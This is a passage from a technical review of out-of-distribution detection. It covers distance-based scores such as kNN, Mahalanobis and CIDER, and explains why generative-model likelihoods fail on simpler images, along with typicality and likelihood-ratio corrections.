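On the same contrastive features, kNN beat SSD+ by almost 25 points. On ordinary features, kNN's good average depends entirely on the Textures dataset. Over the other three datasets it averages 69% (lower is better), slightly worse than the softmax baseline at 67% and well behind the energy score at 60%.

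Sun and colleagues attribute the weak Mahalanobis results to the Gaussian assumption, and report that the features of each class failed a statistical test of normality. With enough data, such a test rejects normality even when the departure is slight, so failing it doesn't show how much the departure harms detection. Vector length may also contribute, since normalisation alone more than halved the Mahalanobis FPR95 of Müller and Hein's contrastive ResNet-50.

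In the earlier CIFAR-10 results with ordinary training, kNN had a lower average FPR95 than Mahalanobis (29% compared with 38%), but Mahalanobis was better on three of the five datasets. On SVHN, FPR95 was 9% for Mahalanobis and 28% for kNN, while on Places365 it was 84% for Mahalanobis and 48% for kNN. The SVHN result fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that house numbers stand out in low-variance directions, to which kNN gives no extra weight.

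### Distance as an estimate of density

Both distance scores can be derived as estimates of probability density in feature space. Let the *n* stored vectors come from a density *p* in *d* dimensions, and let *V* be the volume of a ball of radius 1. A small ball of radius *r* around *z* has volume *Vr<sup>d</sup>*, so it contains a probability of about *p*(*z*) · *Vr<sup>d</sup>*. If the ball just reaches the k-th neighbour, it contains *k* of the *n* stored vectors, a share of *k*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the estimate

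*p̂*(*z*) = *k* / (*n* *V* *r<sub>k</sub><sup>d</sup>*)

and, taking logarithms,

−log *p̂*(*z*) = *d* log *r<sub>k</sub>* + constant

Since *k*, *n*, *V* and *d* are the same for every input, ranking inputs by *r<sub>k</sub>* is the same as ranking them by estimated density. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking. Normalised vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, so *d* is one less than the number of features, and a different constant replaces *V*. The estimated densities themselves are very unstable. With 2,048 features, a 1% increase in *r<sub>k</sub>* lowers the estimate by a factor of about 700 million.

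For the Mahalanobis score, the link follows from the formula for a Gaussian density with mean *μ<sub>k</sub>* and covariance *C* (here *k* is again a class):

log *p<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) = −½ *d<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) − ½ log det(2π*C*)

The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore −2 log *p<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) plus a constant. All classes share *C*, so the constant is the same for each, and the class with the smallest distance has the highest density.

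Distance-based and generative-model methods differ mainly in the space they use and how they estimate density in it. Generative models usually work on pixels, while distance scores work on features and either use nearest neighbours or fit Gaussians. Some methods combine the two by fitting a flow (a type of generative model) to features. The choice of space limits how much a better estimator can help. If a network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same feature vector as a familiar one, the unfamiliar image will look normal even if the feature density is estimated exactly.

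The optimal rule for detecting OOD inputs compares the density of ID inputs with that of OOD inputs, so low ID density is enough on its own only if the OOD density is constant. Sun and colleagues prove that kNN makes the same decisions as an optimal classifier built from the estimated densities, assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where ID inputs are rare. Near-OOD inputs can break this assumption by clustering close to particular classes.

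### Loss of contrast in many dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, the nearest and farthest points can be almost equally far away. A squared distance is a sum with one term for each of the *d* dimensions. If the terms are independent, the sum grows in proportion to *d* but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*d*, so the relative differences between distances shrink. Two random points in a unit square are on average 0.52 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a unit cube with 2,048 dimensions, the average is 18.5 and the standard deviation is 0.24.

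Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) show in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that, with 50,000 random points in that cube, a smaller cube needs sides 0.9958 long to capture an input's ten nearest neighbours. That is nearly the full width of the space. The example is an extreme case, because training gathers real features into classes and so makes them much less evenly spread, and kNN does work with 2,048 features.

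They also derive a bound on how well kNN can tell dense regions from sparse ones. With *m* features and *N* training images, the error is of the order

(*k*/*N*)<sup>1/*m*</sup> + *k*<sup>−1/2</sup>

The first term grows with *k* and the second shrinks, so an intermediate *k* works best. The first term also grows with *m*, so using fewer features should help, as long as the remaining ones still distinguish ID from OOD inputs. But the predicted effect is small. With *k* = 20, 50,000 images and the network's 342 features, the first term is 0.98, and using a quarter of the features lowers it only to 0.91.

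During training, subspace nearest neighbours keeps only the largest weighted feature contributions to each logit, chosen separately for each image and class. An ordinary logit sums the contributions of all features. If four features contribute 3, 2, 0.5 and −1, the ordinary logit is 4.5, and a logit that keeps the top two is 5. At test time, the detector computes the usual kNN distance over all 342 dimensions of the normalised vector, so the gain must come from the changed features.

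For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, keeping only the most relevant quarter of the features lowered average FPR95 from 47.2% to 31.3% and slightly raised accuracy. FPR95 was 42.2% with a random quarter and 64.0% with the least relevant quarter. Keeping only 5% of the features also made detection worse than keeping a quarter. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data, FPR95 fell from 58.3% to 50.1%, about the same as the 50.6% for the energy score on an ordinary network.

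### Contrastive training and CIDER

Ordinary training only requires the logits to separate the classes, so the feature vectors of one class may be widely spread or lie close to those of another. Supervised contrastive training pulls the vectors of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average FPR95 of kNN from 29% to 11%.

Ming, Sun and colleagues argue in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) that contrastive training still leaves the classes too close together. They assume that OOD inputs tend to land between classes. For example, a fox might land between cats and dogs, so moving the two classes further apart would leave the fox further from both.

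Their training method, CIDER, gives each class a prototype *μ<sub>c</sub>*, a running average of the class's normalised vectors, scaled back to length 1. It then minimises two losses. With *N* images, *C* classes and *c*(*i*) the class of image *i*, the compactness loss is

*L*<sub>comp</sub> = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log [ exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*·*μ*<sub>*c*(*i*)</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*·*μ<sub>j</sub>*/τ) ]

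This is the usual classification loss with similarity to a prototype in place of the logit, and it falls as each image moves towards its own prototype. The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The dispersion loss is

*L*<sub>dis</sub> = (1/*C*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log [ (1/(*C* − 1)) Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> exp(*μ<sub>i</sub>*·*μ<sub>j</sub>*/τ) ]

It falls as the prototypes move apart. CIDER minimises *L*<sub>dis</sub> + 2*L*<sub>comp</sub>.

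On CIFAR-10, the average angle between class prototypes was 67° after ordinary training, 76° after contrastive training and 88° with CIDER. Ten prototypes can all be separated from one another by at most 96°, so CIDER left little room for further separation. The angle between an image and the prototype of its own class was almost the same after contrastive training (22°) and with CIDER (21°).

For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 over five datasets was as follows:

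| Training | Mahalanobis (%) | kNN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 67.2 | 60.2 |
| CIDER | 44.4 | 46.9 |

Improving the features helped more than improving the distance. With CIDER's features, the Mahalanobis score slightly outperformed kNN, so the advantage of dropping the Gaussian assumption depends on how the features are trained.

Ming and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the dispersion loss, although they call dispersion the key to detection. Adding this loss to the compactness loss raised average AUROC from 85.7% to 87.7%, but AUROC rose by 10.6 points on LSUN and fell by 6.2 on Places365. With the dispersion loss alone, classification accuracy was 2%, because nothing then trained the network to associate an image with its class.

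### Boxes around the training features

Later summaries of the data are designed to take less space than stored vectors and fit more closely than a Gaussian. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) splits each class into clusters and represents each cluster as a box, storing only the lowest and highest value of every feature. The score is the number of features that fall outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class. If that box spans 0.2 to 0.6 on one feature and 0 to 0.3 on another, the input (0.7, 0.1) scores 1, because only its first feature is outside the limits. A variant adds up how far the values lie outside the limits, which gives 0.1 here.

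The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the class, or about 70 for a CIFAR-10 class. About 700 boxes then replace 50,000 stored vectors, and a user can add new data by widening a box. But a box ignores how features vary together. If two features always rise and fall together, an input where one is high and the other low still falls inside the box. Splitting the classes into small clusters reduces the empty regions of the boxes where such inputs fall.

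The boxes can also cover earlier layers, where the method records each channel's minimum, maximum and share of active positions. On CIFAR-100, adding earlier layers raised far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to as much as 90.0%, but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%. Low-level patterns distinguish images of house numbers from object photographs, but differ little between two sets of object photographs.

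*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses information that the final feature vector loses. Each feature in a ResNet is the average of a map of activations, so maps with the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 4 give the same feature. Catalyst multiplies an existing score by a factor computed from the maps' maxima, spreads or means. Hassan and colleagues report that this also improves kNN, though Catalyst's overall gains are smaller on near-OOD data.

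### One prototype or many

The most compact summary is a single vector per class. CTM, an existing detector described by Wang and Xiao (2026) in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averages the training vectors of each class and scores an input by its angle to the closest average. Wang and Xiao show that a score based on several stored examples per class ranks inputs in nearly the same order as CTM if the examples lie close to their average and all classes have the same spread.

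A varied class may need more than one prototype. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, let the number change during training. Their method, PID, splits a prototype in two when the images assigned to it vary more than twice as much as the class average. Later it removes prototypes that are too close to another class relative to their distance from the nearest prototype of their own class. On CIFAR-100 the total rose to 726 and then fell to 168, an average of fewer than two per class. PID uses the prototypes only to shape the features, and its final detector uses the Mahalanobis distance.

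PID had an average FPR95 of 25.3% on five datasets, compared with 33.4% for PALM, an earlier method with a fixed number of prototypes. Changing the factor in PID's splitting rule from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 raises its FPR95 to 36.7% or 38.6%, respectively, which is worse than PALM.

The same networks, all trained on CIFAR-100, did worse on CIFAR-10 as they improved on the other data:

| Method | Average FPR95 on five datasets (%) | AUROC on CIFAR-10 (%) |
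|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary training | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| kNN, contrastive training | 60.2 | 75.9 |
| CIDER | 47.0 | 73.3 |
| PALM | 33.4 | 70.2 |
| PID | 25.3 | 67.7 |

Peng and colleagues still report the best average on near-OOD data for PID, but most of its lead over PALM there comes from one set of resized ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, the plain softmax score has a higher AUROC than every method trained for distance. This may be because training that pulls each class's features together also pulls in those of similar objects from unseen classes.

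Wang and Xiao examine a related effect in networks that are already trained. They move each test input's features towards the known classes before scoring it, which can make OOD inputs look more familiar too. Suppose an ID input scores 3 and an OOD input scores 4, and the shift lowers them to 2.5 and 2. Both are now closer to a class, but the OOD input wrongly scores lower than the ID input. Leaving ties aside, the change in AUROC equals the share of ID–OOD pairs whose order the shift corrects minus the share whose correct order it reverses. In their experiments, a rule that raised AUROC on held-out validation data consistently lowered it on the target benchmarks.

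## The likelihood of a generative model, and its failure on simple images

A distance score can't use information that the network dropped because its task didn't need it. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, describe the extreme case of a classifier that can solve its task from the first pixel alone, and so would answer confidently on any image with a familiar first pixel. A generative model avoids this problem because it assigns a density to the whole input.

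### The case for density

Bishop argued for using density to detect novel inputs in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Industry had been slow to adopt neural networks, partly because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in daily use. Bishop identified inputs unlike the training data as an important source of error, and tested a numerical measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

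Bishop's rule is to fit a density *p* to the training data and flag an input *x* when *p*(*x*) falls below a threshold. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, explain that the user can choose the threshold so that the accepted region holds, say, 95% of the distribution, but that infinitely many regions hold 95%. For a standard one-dimensional Gaussian, these include all values between −1.96 and 1.96, all values below 1.64, and all values except those within 0.06 of zero. Bishop's rule selects the first because it is the smallest region that holds 95%.

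The rule needs no class labels and applies to any type of data for which one can fit a density. It also needs no examples of OOD inputs, which Choi and colleagues consider a major advantage when anomalies are rare, as with epileptic seizures, or when an adversary invents new ones. On a set of credit-card transactions, a generative model trained only on normal transactions detected fraud with an AUROC of 94.6%. A classifier also trained on known frauds reached 99.1%, but it benefited from test frauds that resembled the training frauds.

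### How a model gives a likelihood

Maximum likelihood training adjusts the parameters of these generative models to raise the average log *p*(*x*) over the training data. Since a density integrates to 1, raising it in one place lowers it in others, but the training objective doesn't specify where. The model is never trained to distinguish the training images from images of anything else.

A normalizing flow is a network *f* that turns an image *x* into a vector *z* of the same size and also works in reverse. The usual model assumes that *z* follows a standard Gaussian, with density *p<sub>z</sub>*. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

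log *p*(*x*) = log *p<sub>z</sub>*(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. Suppose the data are single numbers and *f* doubles them, so *z* = 2*x*. The Gaussian density at *z* = 0 is 0.40, and the density at *x* = 0 is 2 × 0.40 = 0.80, because the same probability fits into half the width.

Computing a determinant for a whole image would be slow, so flows use layers whose determinants are easy to compute. Glow, the flow used in most of the experiments below, has coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. For example, if the input is (1, 3) and the unchanged 1 gives a scale of 2 and a shift of −5, the output is (1, 2 × 3 − 5) = (1, 1). To recover the input, the layer computes the same scale and shift from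 the 1, then subtracts the shift and divides by the scale. The layer adds the sum of the logarithms of the scales to the volume term, which is log 2 in this example.

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN treats the image as a sequence of *D* values and predicts each one from those before it. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a likelihood:

*p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) · *p*(*x*<sub>2</sub>|*x*<sub>1</sub>) · … · *p*(*x<sub>D</sub>*|*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*D*−1</sub>)

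If an image has three values, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn, its likelihood is 1/64.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps an image to a distribution over short codes *z*, and a decoder, which maps a code back to an image. The exact likelihood would require an integral over every possible code. The model computes a lower bound instead, the evidence lower bound:

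log *p*(*x*) ≥ E<sub>*q*(*z*|*x*)</sub>[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term measures how well the decoder reproduces the image from the encoder's codes *q*(*z*|*x*). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as these codes depart from *p*(*z*), the model's prior distribution of codes. If the first term is −2,000 and the second is 30, log *p*(*x*) is at least −2,030. A low bound doesn't prove the likelihood is low, because the encoder may produce poor codes for an unfamiliar image. Choi and colleagues used a version that draws 16 codes per image, which gives a tighter bound.

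### Bits per dimension

Log-likelihoods grow with the size of the image, so papers usually report bits per dimension:

BPD = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*) / *D*

A lower value means a higher likelihood. The three-value image above has −log<sub>2</sub>(1/64) = 6 bits, or 2 bits per dimension. The unit comes from data compression, where a program built on the model can store the image in about −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*) bits. Without compression, a pixel value with 256 levels takes 8 bits.

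For a continuous density, the negative log-likelihood also depends on the scale of the data. Dividing all pixel values by 256 squeezes the space by that factor in each dimension, which lowers the negative log-likelihood by 8 bits per dimension. The shift is the same for every image, so their ranking doesn't change. Other reversible changes of representation can alter the ranking, and Le Lan and Dinh use this to explain why density fails as a detector.

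### House numbers score as more likely than the training data

By 2017, using density to catch unfamiliar inputs had prominent supporters, and speakers on a workshop panel suggested it again that year. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea on Glow, PixelCNN and a VAE. They trained each model on one set of images and expected it to give lower likelihoods to test images from another. Instead, all three models gave higher likelihoods to MNIST's handwritten digits when trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and to SVHN's house numbers when trained on CIFAR-10.

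The table also includes later PixelCNN results from *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021). KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. All values are in bits per dimension.

| Model | Training data | ID test images | OOD test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | FashionMNIST | 2.96 | MNIST: 1.83 |
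| Glow | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | SVHN: 2.39 |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | MNIST: 1.50 |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | KMNIST: 2.48 |
| PixelCNN | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | SVHN: 2.13 |
| PixelCNN | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | CelebA: 3.33 |

Bishop's rule requires OOD images to be less likely than ID images, but only the faces in the last row are. Under Glow, the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 1.07 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions this adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house number has a density about 10<sup>990</sup> times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

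The models had still learned something specific to their training data. A Glow model trained on SVHN needs only 2.06 bits per dimension for house numbers, while the one trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.39, which means it assigns them a lower likelihood. But a detector has to compare different images under the same model, and the CIFAR-10 model assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than it assigns CIFAR-10 images.

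Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods is shifted upwards, so a few odd images aren't distorting the averages. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout.

Choi and colleagues found the same effect independently. With −log *p*(*x*) from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the OOD score, they report these AUROC values:

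| OOD test images | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| SVHN | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 images turned upside down | 50.6 |
| CelebA | 75.6 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.8 |
| Random noise | 100 |

Reversing the score would fix the SVHN result, but AUROC would then fall to about 6% on ImageNet and to zero on noise. The direction of the error depends on the OOD data, which a user doesn't know in advance.

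The most extreme likelihoods belong to images with no content. A plain grey image takes 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, and a black one takes 0.34 under their FashionMNIST model. Random noise takes 15.8 bits under the CIFAR-10 model, nearly twice the 8 bits of uncompressed storage. The likelihood therefore detects noise well but fails on images that are simpler than the training data.

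### Swapping the datasets

The failure depends on which dataset the model is trained on. A Glow model trained on SVHN correctly assigns CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood, and one trained on MNIST does the same for FashionMNIST. In the VAE experiments of Choi and colleagues, AUROC was 42.3% for detecting digits with a model trained on clothing, but 100% for detecting clothing with a model trained on digits. A benchmark that included only the second case would make the likelihood look like a perfect detector.

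Other pairs of datasets show the same pattern. Glow models trained on CelebA or ImageNet give higher likelihoods to SVHN than to their own test images. The ImageNet model also gives higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though by a smaller margin. The model trained on CIFAR-10, however, detects small ImageNet images well. The datasets seem to be ordered by simplicity, from SVHN to ImageNet, and a model fails when the OOD data are simpler than its training data.

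Choi and colleagues found that a VAE trained on clothing reconstructed clothes well but made digits barely recognisable. Yet the reconstruction errors, which make up most of the likelihood, were about the same for both. A large mistake in what the picture shows can add no more to the error than many small differences in the shading of a shirt.

### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

The same effect appears with a standard Gaussian, where the density is known exactly. Let an ID input be a vector *x* of 3,072 independent values, as many as a CIFAR image has, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log-density is

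log *p*(*x*) = −(3,072/2) log(2π) − ‖*x*‖²/2

The first term is −2,823 nats (units of natural logarithm) for every input. For ID inputs, the squared length ‖*x*‖² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so their average log-density is −2,823 − 1,536 = −4,359 nats.

Now suppose the OOD inputs come from a Gaussian with the same mean but half the standard deviation, which for images would mean half the contrast. Each squared coordinate averages 0.25, so the average log-density is −2,823 − 384 = −3,207 nats.

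| Input | Distance from the centre | Log-density (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the distribution | 0 | −2,823 |
| Average OOD input | 27.7 | −3,207 |
| Average ID input | 55.4 | −4,359 |

The OOD inputs have a log-density 1,152 nats higher on average. The log-density of ID inputs has a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so practically every OOD input has a higher density than every ID input. With −log *p*(*x*) as the OOD score, AUROC is 0%. Fitting the model better would not improve this, because the model in this example is the true distribution.

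### Lower variance raises the likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues extended this reasoning from the Gaussian to flows. Let *p*\* be the distribution of the training data and *q* that of the OOD data, and assume that both have the same mean *x*<sub>0</sub>. They approximated log *p* by its second-order Taylor expansion around *x*<sub>0</sub>. The constant terms cancel when one subtracts the two averages, and the linear terms vanish because the means are equal. This leaves

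E<sub>*q*</sub>[log *p*(*x*)] − E<sub>*p*\*</sub>[log *p*(*x*)] ≈ ½ Tr{*B* (Σ<sub>*q*</sub> − Σ<sub>*p*\*</sub>)}

Here *B* is the matrix of second derivatives of log *p* at *x*<sub>0</sub>, the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the Gaussian example, *B* has −1 along its diagonal and the variances differ by 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The formula gives ½ × 3,072 × 0.75 = 1,152, which is exact because the logarithm of a Gaussian density has no terms above second order.

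To apply this to Glow, they first had to deal with the volume term. When they split the likelihood into its two parts, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, and the volume term reversed the order. They therefore trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers only shift values and do not scale them, so that the volume term is the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood. For this version, the formula becomes

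difference ≈ (12.3 *a*<sub>1</sub>² + 6.5 *a*<sub>2</sub>² + 14.5 *a*<sub>3</sub>²) / (2σ²)

The three numbers, one for each colour channel, are the amounts by which the pixel variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN. For example, the total variance over all pixel positions in the first channel is 61.9 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6 for SVHN. The factors *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>3</sub> depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian for *z*. Squares are never negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network's weights. This fits the observation that five separately trained models behaved alike.

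The analysis also explains the order of the datasets. ImageNet has the highest pixel variance, followed by the two CIFAR sets and then SVHN. Because their average pixel values are nearly the same, a dataset with lower variance sits inside one with higher variance, close to the peak of the density. To test this directly, Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which lowers their variance, and the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose.

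The formula is a rough approximation. The mean values of the two datasets differ by up to 38 levels out of 255 at some positions, and the final expression doesn't apply to the ordinary Glow model, whose volume term changes from image to image. The formula also uses only the variance of individual pixels. Shuffling the pixels within each colour channel leaves the total variance roughly unchanged, so the formula would predict almost the same likelihood for a shuffled photograph. A model that predicts pixels from their neighbours would assign the shuffled version a far lower likelihood.

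Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, add that a second-order expansion treats the model as a single Gaussian, which does not fit data with separate clusters, such as shoes and trousers. In a two-dimensional test, they trained a flow on two clusters and scored points from the gap between them. The average log-likelihood was −4.9 in the gap and −3.3 for the training distribution, a small difference for points that barely overlap with the data. They attribute this to the single Gaussian that the flow assumes for *z*, and their example shows that a model can misplace density even in two dimensions.

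### The typical set

In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the density is highest at the centre, yet practically no samples fall near it. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, and in many dimensions the volume near the centre is tiny. Halving a ball's radius from 55.4 to 27.7 divides its volume by 2<sup>3,072</sup>, or about 10<sup>925</sup>, but raises the density at its surface by a factor of only about 10<sup>500</sup>. Fewer than one in 10<sup>424</sup> samples therefore land within 27.7 of the centre. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between radii of about 53 and 58.

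This shell is the Gaussian's typical set, the region where nearly all samples of a distribution fall. In general, an input belongs to the typical set if its log-density is close to the average:

|−log *p*(*x*) − *h*| ≤ ε

Here *h* is the entropy, the average of −log *p*(*x*) over samples from the distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. For the Gaussian, *h* is 4,359 nats. The value of −log *p*(*x*) is 1,152 nats below *h* for the half-contrast inputs and 1,536 below it for the centre, so both lie outside the typical set despite their high density. The textbook definition averages −log *p* over a long sequence of independent samples. Using it for one image assumes that the image's many dimensions can stand in for those samples, which is true for the Gaussian but less clear for pixels that depend on one another.

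Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues conjecture in a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), that deep generative models behave in the same way. They illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. That image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution look like noise. Similarly, a plain black image had the highest density of any input they tried on their FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one. Their CIFAR-10 model never generated anything that looked like a house number. Bishop's rule can't catch such inputs because it flags only densities that are too low.

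A two-sided rule can also fail, because log-density reduces the whole input to one number, and a very strange input can have an ordinary value. For example, the vector whose first value is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 values are all zero has a log-density of −4,359, exactly the ID average. It therefore belongs to the typical set by the definition above, even though its first value lies 55 standard deviations from the mean.

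Real flows also match the shell description only loosely. If Glow mapped its training images to a standard Gaussian as intended, their *z* vectors would lie near a radius of 55.4. Choi and colleagues found that CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images all had average radii between 42 and 54, so even the training images fell short of the shell on average. They consider it premature to treat typicality as the only reason models trained on CIFAR-10 accept SVHN images.

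## Scores that correct the likelihood

The methods in this section compare a generative model's likelihood with a reference, such as the likelihood under a second model, the size of a compressed file or the average likelihood over the training data. The choice of reference determines which OOD inputs the score can detect.

### Comparing two densities

Suppose a user knew the density of the OOD inputs, *p*<sub>out</sub>, as well as that of the ID inputs, *p*<sub>in</sub>. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, the best score would then be the likelihood ratio

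*S*(*x*) = log *p*<sub>out</sub>(*x*) − log *p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*)

The likelihood ratio *p*<sub>in</sub>/*p*<sub>out</sub>, where *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> are the densities of in-distribution and OOD inputs, catches at least as many OOD inputs as any other score at the same false-alarm rate. Bishop's rule is the special case in which *p*<sub>out</sub> is the same everywhere.

The Gaussian example shows how much the second density can matter. The OOD inputs there had half the standard deviation of the ID inputs, and −log *p*<sub>in</sub> gave an AUROC of 0%. The ratio works out as

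*S*(*x*) = 2,129 − 1.5‖*x*‖²

which averages 977 for OOD inputs and −2,479 for ID inputs. AUROC rises to practically 100%, although the model of the ID data is the same as before.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, therefore object to calling the ratio a "fix" for a broken likelihood. They consider the ratio the principled method and don't find it paradoxical that the density alone fails. In their view, the successful methods, starting with Bishop's, compare two datasets and differ mainly in how they construct the second one. Constructing it is the difficult part, because a real user doesn't know *p*<sub>out</sub>.

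### A second model for the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, construct the second dataset by adding noise to the first. They assume that an input has a background part *x<sub>B</sub>*, such as the black area around a shirt, and a semantic part *x<sub>S</sub>*, such as the shirt itself. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is a product:

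*p*(*x*) = *p*(*x<sub>B</sub>*) · *p*(*x<sub>S</sub>*)

A simple background can make the whole product large even when the semantic part is unfamiliar. To cancel it, Ren and colleagues train two models with the same architecture:

1. Train the main model *p* on the original data.
2. Go through a copy of the data, select each pixel or letter with probability *μ*, and replace the selected ones with random values.
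3. Train the background model *p*<sub>0</sub> on this copy.
4. Score a new input by *S*(*x*) = log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) − log *p*(*x*).

With the right amount of noise, the shapes of the objects are lost but the general statistics remain. If both models then fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels and the score becomes

*S*(*x*) ≈ log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x<sub>S</sub>*) − log *p*(*x<sub>S</sub>*)

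Suppose the background of a shirt image contributes −500 to the log-likelihood under both the main model and the background model, while the shirt contributes −1,000 under the main model and −1,400 under the background model. In a digit image, the background contributes −200 and the digit −700 under both models. The main model gives the digit image the higher log-likelihood, −900 against −1,500. Subtracting the main model's log-likelihood from the background model's gives a ratio score of −400 for the shirt image and 0 for the digit image, so the digit image now looks more unusual.

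Both assumptions hold only roughly. An object's position determines where the background is, so the parts aren't independent. The random replacements also alter the background.

#### Bacteria and images

Ren and colleagues developed the method for identifying bacteria from DNA fragments, which could help diagnose infections. They cite estimates that 60 to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown, so a classifier in use would often receive sequences from classes it was never trained on.

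They built a benchmark by splitting the bacteria by discovery date. Ten classes discovered before 2011 are the training data, 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 are for tuning, and 60 discovered later are the OOD test data. Each input is a sequence of 250 letters. The generative model is an LSTM, a network that reads the sequence and predicts each letter from those before it.

The likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. This share varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, but related groups often have similar values, so it does little to distinguish new classes from known ones. In clothing images, the log-likelihood similarly depended on the share of black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The last column shows results when the background model is trained with a penalty on large weights, which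 also keeps it from learning fine detail.

| ID and OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio, noise only | Ratio, noise and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 8.9 | 97.3 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 9.5 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Bacterial DNA | 62.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |

On images, the likelihood ratio almost completely reverses the failure. Per-pixel maps support the explanation, because black pixels dominated the likelihood, while the ratio depended mostly on the object's pixels. The clothing items that the ratio rated most likely to be out-of-distribution were striped dresses and sandals with high straps, so false alarms would fall on rare items from known classes.

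The gain is smaller on DNA, which is the harder and more realistic test. The ratio was the best method Ren and colleagues tried there. An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 69.5%, the softmax baseline 63.4% and the Mahalanobis distance 52.5%. At a true positive rate of 80%, the ratio still had a false positive rate of 47%, down from 66% for the likelihood.

New bacteria were easier to detect the more their genomes differed from the training classes. The ratio had an AUROC of 90.4% on *Moorea*, which is genetically distant, but only 51.4% on *Leclercia* and 53.5% on *Lelliottia*, the two closest to the training data. The classifier ensemble was worse on average but reached 80.7% and 86.6% on these two. On *Dietzia* the ratio did better, with 79.6% against the ensemble's 30.6%. The two methods evidently use different information, which can't be seen from an average over 60 classes.

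#### Choosing the noise rate

The method's performance depends on the noise level *μ*. The background model is nearly a copy of the main model if *μ* is too low, and learns nothing useful if *μ* is too high. In one DNA experiment without the weight penalty, AUROC on the tuning classes was 55.1% at *μ* = 0.01 and 76.3% at *μ* = 0.2.

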